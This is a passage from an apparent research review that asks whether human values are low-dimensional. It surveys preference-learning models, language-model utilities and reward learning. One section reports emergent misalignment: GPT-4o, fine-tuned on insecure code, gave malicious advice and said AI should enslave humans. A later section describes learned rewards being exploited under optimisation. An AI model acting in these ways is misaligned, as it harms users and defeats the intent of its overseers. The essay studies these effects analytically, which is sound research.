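| Answers from each new user | Shared weights only | With individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The last column is a learning curve that rises and then levels off. It rises because individual weights estimated from five answers mostly fit noise and make predictions worse, and more answers reduce this error. Someone who plotted only this column could mistake its flattening for an elbow produced by a few personal dimensions. A learning curve for one person therefore needs a second line showing how well the average person's weights would have done.

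### Planted differences

A method that finds no individual differences may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data where they had planted some. They created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge responses from the same pool. In one dataset, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of unseen choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four datasets, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's direction did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

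They also added an artificial disagreement to the real PRISM data by choosing a direction in the embedding, dividing the users into two groups with opposite preferences along it, and altering the embeddings to match. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough answers per person to detect a disagreement of that size.

The control does not show that the method would detect a disagreement of ordinary size, because the planted disagreement was very large. At the weakest nonzero setting reported, the added difference was half as long as the typical difference between the embeddings of two responses. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions of the embedding, a typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, so the planted one was about 32 times as large. Real differences are not spread evenly, and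 the ratio would be smaller along the directions in which responses vary most.

The artificial users were also easier to predict than real people, because they answered without error and Eldagla and colleagues excluded pairs between which a user was almost indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted preferences instead of someone else's.

### What the null result leaves open

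Error in estimating individual weights can hide real differences between users. The median user had about 135 comparisons for fitting, so eight unpenalised weights would raise the log-loss by about 8/270, or 0.03. That is a large increase for data this noisy, since a model that assigns 67% probability to its predicted answer every time, and is right 67% of the time, has a log-loss only 0.06 below guessing. Individual differences could therefore be half as informative as all the preferences the group shares and still bring no net gain. Penalising the weights reduces the error but also shrinks the differences the researcher is looking for.

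The embeddings might also have lost the relevant information. They came from a reward model that other researchers had trained on pooled preferences, and Reward Basis Decomposition used them unchanged. Training on pooled preferences encourages a network to represent what makes a response good for most people, but not traits that half of them like and half dislike. If two responses differ in political outlook and their embeddings barely reflect this, no weighting of the embeddings can predict who will prefer which. PReF trained its network on answers labelled by user, which could preserve such traits, but those users were simulated. A better comparison would be to train the network itself on Community Alignment with users identified.

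A noise ceiling would help interpret the 67%. If the same users agreed with themselves on only 70% of repeated comparisons, the shared preference would already account for nearly everything predictable. If they agreed with themselves on 87%, as people did on the controversial kidney questions, the method could have missed large individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the method can recover from these data and don't claim that people have the same preferences.

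The null result is weak evidence for or against Zarncke's thesis, which concerns the signals within each person, because the result would be the same whether everyone shared ten values or a thousand.

### What the shared preference consists of

Eldagla and colleagues tried to describe the shared preference in words. For each of eleven concepts, such as helpfulness and creativity, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed only in that concept, and used the average difference between the responses' embeddings as the concept's direction. The shared preference aligned more closely than random directions did with seven of the eleven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness, fluency and formatting. Length did not explain the shared preference, since always choosing the response with more words was right only 50.8% of the time.

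These names are a poor guide to the number of dimensions. The directions for safety and for values were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Together, the eleven concept directions had an effective rank of only 3.5. The directions also changed with the language model that wrote the examples. Between two models, the average cosine for the same concept was 0.67, and for repetition it was negative, meaning the two directions were partly opposite. A researcher who labels a latent dimension "confidence" may therefore be describing how one model writes confident text.

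The shared preference was not universal either. The version learned from PRISM correctly predicted 59.8% of test comparisons in Community Alignment, below the existing reward model's 63.6%. But the two datasets had different participants, prompts and responses, so the two groups' preferences could still be similar along the dimensions that matter to both.

### Principal components of preference data

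In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions without using any information about who answered. They used about 550,000 comparisons, some made by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred response to get a difference z. They then applied principal component analysis to these differences and used each resulting direction as a reward function. The analysis finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next most variance, and so on.

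A scree plot of these components may look like a measure of how many dimensions human preferences have, but the preferences hardly affect it. The analysis uses the average of zzᵀ, a table that multiplies every entry of z by every other. In the town example, the clinic minus the library is (2, −2) for a resident who prefers the clinic and (−2, 2) for one who prefers the library. Both give the same products:

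| | Health | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | −4 |
| Learning | −4 | 4 |

The spectrum of the average of zzᵀ depends only on how the two responses in each pair differ. Reversing every answer in the dataset, or replacing the answers with coin tosses, would leave that average unchanged. If developers collected comparisons between long and short responses, length would dominate the first component even if nobody cared about length.

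Luo and colleagues assume that the differences have an average of zero, which researchers can arrange by subtracting the average difference, μ, from each one. This changes the table from the average of zzᵀ to that average minus μμᵀ. The answers affect the table only through μμᵀ, which has rank 1 and lies along the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. That average difference is the most direct evidence of what people like, and the subtraction removes it.

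Luo and colleagues do offer a mathematical reason to expect the components to match preferences. When utilities are small, they approximate the condition for the best weights w in a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty of size λ as

cΣw − 2λw = 0,

where Σ is the covariance table of the differences and c is a constant. This would make w one of the principal directions, with a variance of 2λ/c. But expanding the logistic curve gives c = −1/4, so the variance would have to be −8λ, and no variance is negative. The only solution is w = 0. This makes sense, because after the average difference has gone, the Bradley–Terry model has no reason to favour any direction over its opposite. Luo and colleagues describe the connection as approximate, but the approximation does not support it.

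The components can still be useful for prediction. Given a few examples of a new preference, the method gives more weight to the components that predict them well. It uses the answers at this stage. On five kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour, it reached 90.0% accuracy after five examples of each, compared with 71.4% for a single reward function trained on all the comparisons. Replacing the principal components with random directions still gave 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from.

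Accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 reward functions, which were 50 components and their opposites. This doesn't mean that values have 50 dimensions, because the components are ranked by how much the responses vary along them, and a preference about a rare feature could depend on a much lower-ranked component. With only three examples, fewer functions sometimes worked better, so the best number again depended on the amount of data. The "users" in these tests were benchmark categories, not people, and each had one consistent preference.

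The first component alone scored 73.5% on a general benchmark, about the same as the trained reward function's 73.3%. The embeddings already contained information about preferences because they came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, and such training tends to spread good and bad responses far apart. The first component could therefore score well even if the analysis that produced it did not use preferences.

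### How accuracy grows with pooled data

Pooling answers from more people helps mainly with learning the reward functions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF's predictions for simulated PRISM users improved steadily with more training data and with larger networks, and that the performance differences between network sizes shrank as the data grew. These improvements need not be related to k, because a single reward function has to score any response to any prompt, and learning it can take a very large number of comparisons even if people judge on that dimension alone. PReF's six functions, for instance, come from a network with about half a billion parameters.

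On real answers, accuracy seems to grow slowly as the functions are learned from more users. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments with Community Alignment, accuracy was 66.6% with 140 users, 67.0% with 200, about 67% with 470 and 68.1% with 941. The comparison is rough because the tests used different users. A separate fit to the 200 users gave 70.5% on one split of the data, and its difference from the 67.0% above is larger than the whole increase from 140 to 941 users.

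More data did make the predictions stable. When Eldagla and colleagues divided the 941 users into halves and fitted a model to each, the two shared preference vectors pointed in different directions, with a cosine of only 0.37. Yet their scores for test comparisons correlated at 0.92, and each model predicted the other half's choices almost as well as those of its own half. Responses vary little along most of the 4,096 directions of the embedding, so two sets of weights can differ greatly along those directions and still predict the same choice in nearly every real comparison.

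More pooled data can also shrink the apparent benefit of personalisation. Bose and colleagues fitted models to 20 workers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then tested them on those workers and 20 others. With 100 comparisons from each of the first 20, LoRe was 5.6 points more accurate than a single function for everyone. With 150, its lead fell to 2.8 points, because the single function improved from 60.0% to 63.7% while LoRe gained less than a point. It is unclear whether the formatting fault affected these figures. If it didn't, part of LoRe's early advantage arose because the single function had too little data, not because the workers differed.

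Theory gives a reason for the slow growth when a model must also learn how people differ. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a user's preferences from recorded facts such as age and education. If there are p such facts and the embedding has q numbers, the model needs a table of p × q weights to connect them. For 20 facts and 4,096 numbers, that is 81,920 weights. Limiting the table to rank r reduces the count to about (p + q)r, or 20,580 for rank 5. Lee, Sun and Liu prove that the loss from using the estimated preferences to choose responses is at most of the order of

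√((p + q)r / n),

where n is the number of pooled comparisons, apart from a small term for the chance of failure. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it constant while doubling the rank takes twice as many. New users don't have to answer any questions, but the model can't distinguish two people with the same recorded facts. Its rank also can't exceed the number of facts, so a study that recorded only age, education and country as three numbers would find at most three dimensions.

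## Evidence from language models' choices and internal representations

Language models learn from human writing and then from human judgements, so some writers treat them as indirect evidence about human values. If a model has learned what people care about and needs only a few dimensions to represent it, people's values may have few dimensions too. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, Zarncke supports his thesis with Luo and colleagues' principal components and with an experiment on a small language model. A commenter on the post adds that training a model on one narrow kind of harm can change its behaviour broadly, along one or a few internal directions.

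This inference requires that the values appear in the training text. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the psycho-lexical hypothesis, which holds that language captures all salient values. Yudkowsky's dislike of endless repetition might be an exception, since few people have reason to write about it.

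The small number of dimensions must also come from human values rather than from the way models learn. Zarncke attributes it to evolution, which did not shape language models. Another commenter points out that any effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simple solutions. If that bias produces low-dimensional values in models, the result is evidence about learning rather than about a bottleneck in the human brain.

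Models and people may not share the same dimensions. Ye and colleagues measured the values expressed in text from 33 language models, each under 21 prompts designed to steer it towards particular values. Principal component analysis gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These factors described the models better than Schwartz's human values did. However, the prompts may have created some of this structure, just as Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users may have differed mainly in the ways their profiles did.

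### One utility for each outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. There were 500 outcomes in all, and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers fitted a model named after Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility varies from answer to answer around an average μ with standard deviation σ:

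P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which replaces the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

This utility model predicted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from weighted sums of a model's hidden-layer activations. In larger models, these predicted utilities matched the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did.

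None of this limits the number of considerations behind the choices, because any consistent chooser's preferences fit on one scale. Predicting utility from a weighted sum of hidden-layer activations doesn't limit that number either. Utility is a single number, so one direction in the hidden layer is enough to represent it, no matter how many features contribute.

The larger models also had more similar utilities, so a table of models by outcomes would vary along few dimensions. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this similarity comes from overlapping training data, in which case it doesn't show how much people differ. They also compared language models with more than 30 politicians and party averages on 150 US policies, and the first principal component ran from the political left to the right. But Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' choices, so the component partly reflects how that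 language model represents American politics.

It is also unclear how well the fitted utilities predict behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether a model does better work when success would lead to an outcome it ranks highly, and reports a gap between utilities and behaviour.

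Wording can affect a model's choices more than the outcomes do. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put two versions of the trolley problem to four OpenAI models and found that rewording shifted their answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper concludes that no wording is neutral. A study that uses only one wording could therefore find a single consistent ordering and miss the one another wording would produce.

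### Several orderings in one model

Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single ordering is not enough to predict a model's preferences well. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the pedestrian to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, the city with the larger population and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models repeatedly compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the prompt and the items in both orders.

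Chawla and colleagues tested the single-ordering assumption with a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a resident usually prefers the clinic to the library and the library to the fountain, the resident should choose the clinic over the fountain at least as often as they make either of those choices. The town's first resident satisfies the rule, with frequencies of 73%, 65% and 83% for the three choices. The researchers measured how far the language models' choices fell short of the rule on average, then compared this shortfall with the one in simulations based on a single ordering.

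The shortfall was larger than in the simulations, even with only one wording and one order of presentation considered at a time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but their test assumes that every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues' model has a separate σ for each outcome, so the choices it predicts can violate the rule. Suppose a resident's average utilities are 1 for the clinic, 0.6 for the library and 0 for the fountain. Their opinion of the clinic varies widely (σ = 2), while their opinions of the other two hardly vary (σ = 0.2). The resident then chooses the clinic over the library 58% of the time, the library over the fountain 98% of the time, and the clinic over the fountain only 69%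 of the time. These choices violate the rule by a large margin even though they come from a single ordering.

Cycles are stronger evidence, because unequal noise can't produce them. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few cycles because they compared more varied outcomes, so fewer of the choices were close.

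To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each question, the mixture model picks ordering r with probability πᵣ. It then answers at random with probability αᵣ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry utilities uᵣ of that ordering:

P(A over B) = Σᵣ πᵣ [αᵣ/2 + (1 − αᵣ) / (1 + exp(−(uᵣ(A) − uᵣ(B))))]

To get an effective number of orderings, they applied the formula for effective rank to the probabilities πᵣ. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well:

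| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

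The human figure comes from three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ordering with the largest weight gives priority to children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, and resembles Gemma 4 31B's single ordering. The second gives priority to law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors, over children and pregnant women. The ordering with the smallest weight is unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's.

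These human answers come from many visitors, so the three orderings could belong to different people or to the same people at different moments. The figure of 2.57 therefore doesn't measure how many orderings one person uses, whereas each language model's figure comes from repeated answers by one system. The 2.57 figure also isn't an estimate of k, because several orderings can lie along one dimension.

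Several orderings also appear when the questions have nothing to do with values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, which is actually 19th, 41st in its main ordering and 3rd in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. They interpret the orderings on moral dilemmas as competing systems of value, but confusion about the dilemmas could also produce several orderings.

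The highest figures in the table are the least reliable. The mixture allows at most five orderings, so DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is close to the maximum and could understate the true number. Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and report that it recovers up to four orderings well, although they simulated only one, two, three and five. With five, the utilities in the less common orderings became inaccurate. The method also failed when many orderings were similar or most answers were random.

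Gemma 4 31B has a figure of 1.00 on the moral dilemmas, yet its shortfall there exceeds the simulations by about 3 points, which the mixture doesn't explain. A figure of 1.00 therefore doesn't mean that one ordering explains everything. Switching between orderings can't produce every kind of cycle. Any ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three frequencies in a mixture can't add up to more than 200%. The resident who follows the majority of three attributes makes all three choices every time, so the frequencies add up to 300%. A researcher could look for sums above 200% to find choices that no mixture can explain.

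Chawla and colleagues also tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases it predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and city populations, the extra orderings improved predictions little or not at all, even though several models had an effective number of orderings of about three or more on those tasks.

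### Four components of a trained model

The experiment on a small language model that Zarncke cites comes from *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025). Chaudhury compared the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with a version trained to follow instructions, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from an Anthropic dataset. Each of the model's 16 layers passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Chaudhury copied the activations of one layer at a time from the instruction-trained model into the base model, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much this increased the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

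Patching had the most effect in the middle layers. Chaudhury then kept only the four largest components of the trained model's activations at one layer and found almost the same average effect, 161.6 compared with 160.3 for the full activations. According to the text, the four components explain about 15% of the variance, but the results table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If that means they explain 98.6% of the variance, the similar effect is unsurprising.

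Even if the share is 15%, the components describe everything the trained model represents at that layer, including grammar and topic, not just what training changed. A better test would apply the same analysis to the difference between the two models' activations and check whether four components of the base model's activations have a similar effect. Chaudhury's controls replaced the activations with random noise or with the base model's full activations, so they don't settle this.

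Other details weaken the conclusion. Chaudhury offers a regression as further support, but only one layer had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, meaning that the effect was smaller where training had changed that layer more. It is unclear how far the experiment concerns preference training, because the paper says that the trained model learned by supervised fine-tuning, which uses example responses instead of comparisons. Chaudhury acknowledges that the results cover only one pair of models and a small part of one dataset.

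Even if training produced a four-dimensional change, the model's values could have more than four dimensions, because training can use what the base model already represents. Similarly, a resident who weighs a hundred considerations could change many of their choices by doubling the weight on health, a one-dimensional change that leaves all hundred considerations in place.

### Broad shifts from narrow training

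The commenter's evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* and analyse it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, the model began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans. Adding a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class, prevented the effect.

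The frequency of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later researchers reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. Such an adapter changes one table of a model's weights by adding one column times one row.

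Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a direction in Qwen2.5-14B's activations that could account for these shifts by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from models trained on other harmful data reduced their misalignment.

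However, Soligo and colleagues caution that a single direction does not fully describe misalignment. A rank-1 adapter that produced misalignment had learned a direction with a cosine of only 0.04 to the first direction. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore lead to similar behaviour, perhaps because later layers turn both into the same response. The researchers could also steer the model towards different types of misalignment.

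Nadaf looked for such directions before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions in which the activations differed most. These four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. Sets based on differences in style overlapped even more, but most of the structure shared by the original four sets lay outside the style directions.

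Removing these directions throughout training on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so the result doesn't show that they affect only the broad shift. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, seems better at separating the broad shift from the narrow behaviour. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment tenfold while preserving performance on the trained task.

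Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code with an educational purpose. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. Nadaf studied only one model and chose in advance to keep four directions per subject, so four is not an estimate of how many there are.

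Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They found moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. These results are consistent with a few shared directions whose influence varies by question, but some of the changes could also be specific to particular questions.

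A more basic problem with using these experiments to count the dimensions of values is that their training data mostly vary in one way. Nearly every example pushes the model from good advice towards bad, so researchers should expect to find one main direction even if good advice depends on many considerations. A more informative experiment would train models to trade one good thing for another, such as learning for health or beauty for quiet, and count how many independent directions the trades require.

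### Embeddings of a values questionnaire

Text embeddings offer another way to compare models with people. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used a questionnaire based on Schwartz's refined theory. It has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of 19 values, and people rate how similar they are to the person described. Pellert and colleagues gave embedding models only the descriptions, which the models converted into lists of numbers, and measured how similar those lists were.

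Raw embeddings produced almost no negative similarities, because all the descriptions share general features of language. Pellert and colleagues therefore constructed a vector for these shared features and subtracted it from each embedding, to bring out the opposition between values such as conformity and self-direction. If that vector is close to the average of all the descriptions, the subtraction will make some similarities negative by arithmetic alone, as centring does with people's ratings, although which values appear as opposites still depends on the descriptions.

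The embedding similarities accounted for 55% of the variance in the corresponding human similarities, which implies a correlation of about 0.74 across the 171 pairs of values. Two-dimensional maps of the embeddings also agreed fairly well with maps of pooled human data from 49 countries. The wording of the questions therefore contains much of the information about which values people tend to rate alike.

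This agreement extends Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues' finding that people's judgements of meaning recover much of Schwartz's circle. As with that finding, part of the agreement may reflect the work of the questionnaire's designers, who wrote three similar descriptions for each value and refined them using human answers. The embeddings also contain no information about how much any particular person cares about a value, so even a perfect match with the human map would not predict whether a given resident would choose the clinic or the library.

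The result doesn't estimate the number of dimensions either, because the questionnaire's scoring rules fix the number of values at 19 and the researchers chose to draw the maps in two dimensions. Cross-validation could show how many dimensions the embeddings share with human ratings, but that number would describe how values relate across a population. It could be small because people and text use the same broad categories, even if each person weighs many considerations.

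## What diminishing returns would show about the structure of values

Suppose a researcher plots a resident's learning curve and it bends after about 150 answers. The bend could occur because the resident's values have few dimensions, but it could also have several other causes, and the researcher usually can't tell which from the curve alone.

### Other causes of a bend

The curve may have leveled off because it reached the noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate by repeating questions. If accuracy levels off at 75% and the ceiling is 76%, the model has learned nearly everything there is to learn, and the number of answers it needed is evidence about k. If the ceiling is 87%, the model is missing something that more answers of the same kind won't provide.

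The pool of questions may also be too narrow. A resident with a thousand values and a resident with two will produce similar curves if the projects differ only in health and learning. To check, the researcher can add questions of another kind, such as ones about promises or the care of ageing parents. If the resident has few dimensions and the first questions covered them, the weights already fitted should predict the new answers without refitting. If the pool was narrow, accuracy on the new questions will start near what the average person's weights would give, then rise as the resident answers more of them.

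A bend in the curve caused by fatigue depends on how long the session has run, whereas one caused by a small k depends on the total number of answers. Splitting 300 questions into ten sessions of thirty should therefore move or remove a bend caused by fatigue. Within a single session, if each resident gets the questions in a different random order and the finished model predicts late answers worse than early ones, the residents were probably getting tired.

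Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, can hold a curve down permanently. Eldagla and colleagues add their penalty to the average log-loss per answer, so it doesn't fade as answers accumulate. With a penalty of λ times the squared weight, and choices that are close to even, a feature with variance v keeps a share

v / (v + 8λ)

of its true weight. If λ is 0.125, a feature with a variance of 1 keeps half of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%, even after a million answers. A dimension on which options seldom differ would almost vanish from the model. The remedy is to choose the penalty afresh for each N and to include zero among the candidates. Eldagla and colleagues' null result held at all nine settings they tried, including zero.

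A pretrained language model may have done most of the learning before the resident answers anything. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how much such a model still has to learn. They let training change a model's hundreds of millions of parameters only along d random directions, and looked for the smallest d that gave 90% of the accuracy of full training. To judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 directions and the smaller BERT-Base about 1,600. The number fell as pretraining continued and tended to be lower in larger models.

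The task was the same throughout, so neither 200 nor 1,600 is the number of dimensions of sameness of meaning. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of a description of the task for a reader who already has the model. A bend in a resident's learning curve might likewise reflect what the embeddings already contain. The researcher can check this by repeating the analysis with embeddings from models of different sizes and with scores people assign by hand. The resident's values don't depend on which language model the researcher used, so a bend that moves when the model changes doesn't measure them.

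The bend may depend on the plot's axes. A curve that follows the k/N law appears to bend on linear axes but is straight on logarithmic ones, so researchers should plot the gap to the noise ceiling on both. The axes of the latent space are also arbitrary, so claims about what the dimensions are should rest on quantities that don't change when those axes do, such as each user's overall reward function.

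### One direction and a long description

Even a bend that passed all these checks would show only that a few numbers predict the choices, not that values are simple. In the comments on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one commenter offered the single directions behind emergent misalignment as evidence for low-dimensional values. Someone replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains the concept, and the same is true of a direction for goodness.

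The storage sizes support the objection. If each layer of a model has 4,096 activations, storing one direction at 16 bits per number takes about 8 kilobytes. Storing a model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes 8 gigabytes, about a million times as much.

The objection also applies to Zarncke's sample counts. The k in Abbeel and Ng's formula is the number of features that the learner can already recognise. It does not determine how many examples a learner would need to discover what goodness is, or what an elephant is.

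The first commenter admitted to having been "a bit glib" and gave a more careful version. The direction is a scale on which the model places things according to its concept of goodness, and the concept lies in the weights that the direction activates. But an 8-gigabyte model contains a decent approximation of goodness along with a great deal else, so the approximation takes less than 8 gigabytes to describe. The commenter would like to estimate a concept's description length by measuring what fraction of a model's weights deal with it.

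The same commenter expects fewer than ten principal components to dominate the scree plot. The first would be general goodness, and later ones would capture increasingly subtle disagreements about what is good. The elephant objection doesn't count against this guess, because a scree plot measures the number of dimensions, not the length of their descriptions. No data support the guess yet. Another reply accepts that each dimension may take a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

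The strongest case for few dimensions doesn't depend on values having a short description, because developers start with a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. If people's judgements vary along ten dimensions that the model already represents, a modest number of comparisons could be enough to estimate a person's position on each. This requires the model's concepts to be accurate in situations the comparisons didn't cover, which a learning curve can't establish.

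Another comment disputes the inference from simple innate rewards to simple values. Brains learn from a lifetime of experience as well as from rewards, and experience takes far more information to describe than the rewards do. The amount of information needed to describe the reward function therefore doesn't limit the amount needed to describe what a person comes to value. For example, an innate reward for other people's approval could lead one resident to care about the chess club, another about the war memorial and a third about the night staff at the clinic, depending on whose approval each sought. Even if Zarncke's bottleneck is real, the residents' choices could still have hundreds of dimensions.

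This commenter also concedes that learned values should tend somewhat towards simplicity and evidently don't use up all the brain's spare capacity. The commenter adds that with unlimited computing power, even a very short description of these values might be enough, since simple physical laws generated the experience they were learned from.

Zarncke could answer that innate rewards still operate in adults, so a learned value that never brings reward should fade. The innate reward channels would then limit which values last, even if they don't limit which values people acquire. Researchers could test this by following the same people for years. A learning curve from a few weeks of answers measures the number of dimensions in people's current choices, regardless of how many innate channels there are.

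### A dimension that affects one comparison in fifty

A model that predicts almost every comparison correctly can still lead to bad choices, because a system that searches for the best option doesn't sample options at random. Suppose software generates designs for the town's clinic, and a model with two dimensions, health and learning, predicts how a resident would choose between them. One design in a hundred has a generator running all night next to people's houses. The resident finds this intolerable, but the model has no dimension for quiet.

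Two designs drawn at random differ in this respect 2% of the time, so leaving out quiet lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. In a test with a hundred random comparisons, about two would involve the generator, and the researcher could easily mistake the errors for random variation.

Now let a system choose the design with the highest predicted utility. Among quiet designs, predicted utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Noisy designs have a mean of 3 with the same spread, because the generator lets the clinic treat patients around the clock. The resident's actual utility for a noisy design is 10 lower than the prediction. The averages for the chosen design depend on how many designs the system considers:

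| Designs considered | Chance that the chosen design is noisy | Predicted utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 49% | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 4.5 | −5.1 |

The resident benefits when the system searches ten designs and suffers when it searches a thousand, even though the model and its accuracy on random pairs are the same. The larger search does harm because noisy designs tend to treat more patients. If they treated no more patients than quiet ones, the chosen design would be noisy 1% of the time, however many designs the system considered.

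In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap between prediction and optimisation in simulated robots. They trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons labelled using a known reward function. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward correctly predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons, but a robot that optimised it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. For a robot that scratches an itch, the learned reward was right on 92.8% of comparisons, but success rates were 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one.

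In the training data the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the learned feeding reward favoured a lower signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. Optimising this reward then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In these experiments the model had access to everything the true reward depended on, so adding dimensions would not have prevented the failure. Tien and colleagues also found cases in which higher accuracy on held-out comparisons went with worse behaviour.

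Small errors can have large effects in theory as well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate goal on the way to a final one. If the learned reward even slightly rewards the intermediate goal, the agent may stay there permanently, because moving on means a long period without reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature, and gives an example in which optimisation lowers the share of acceptable results even though the reward looked predictive in training.

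### When omitted attributes are costly

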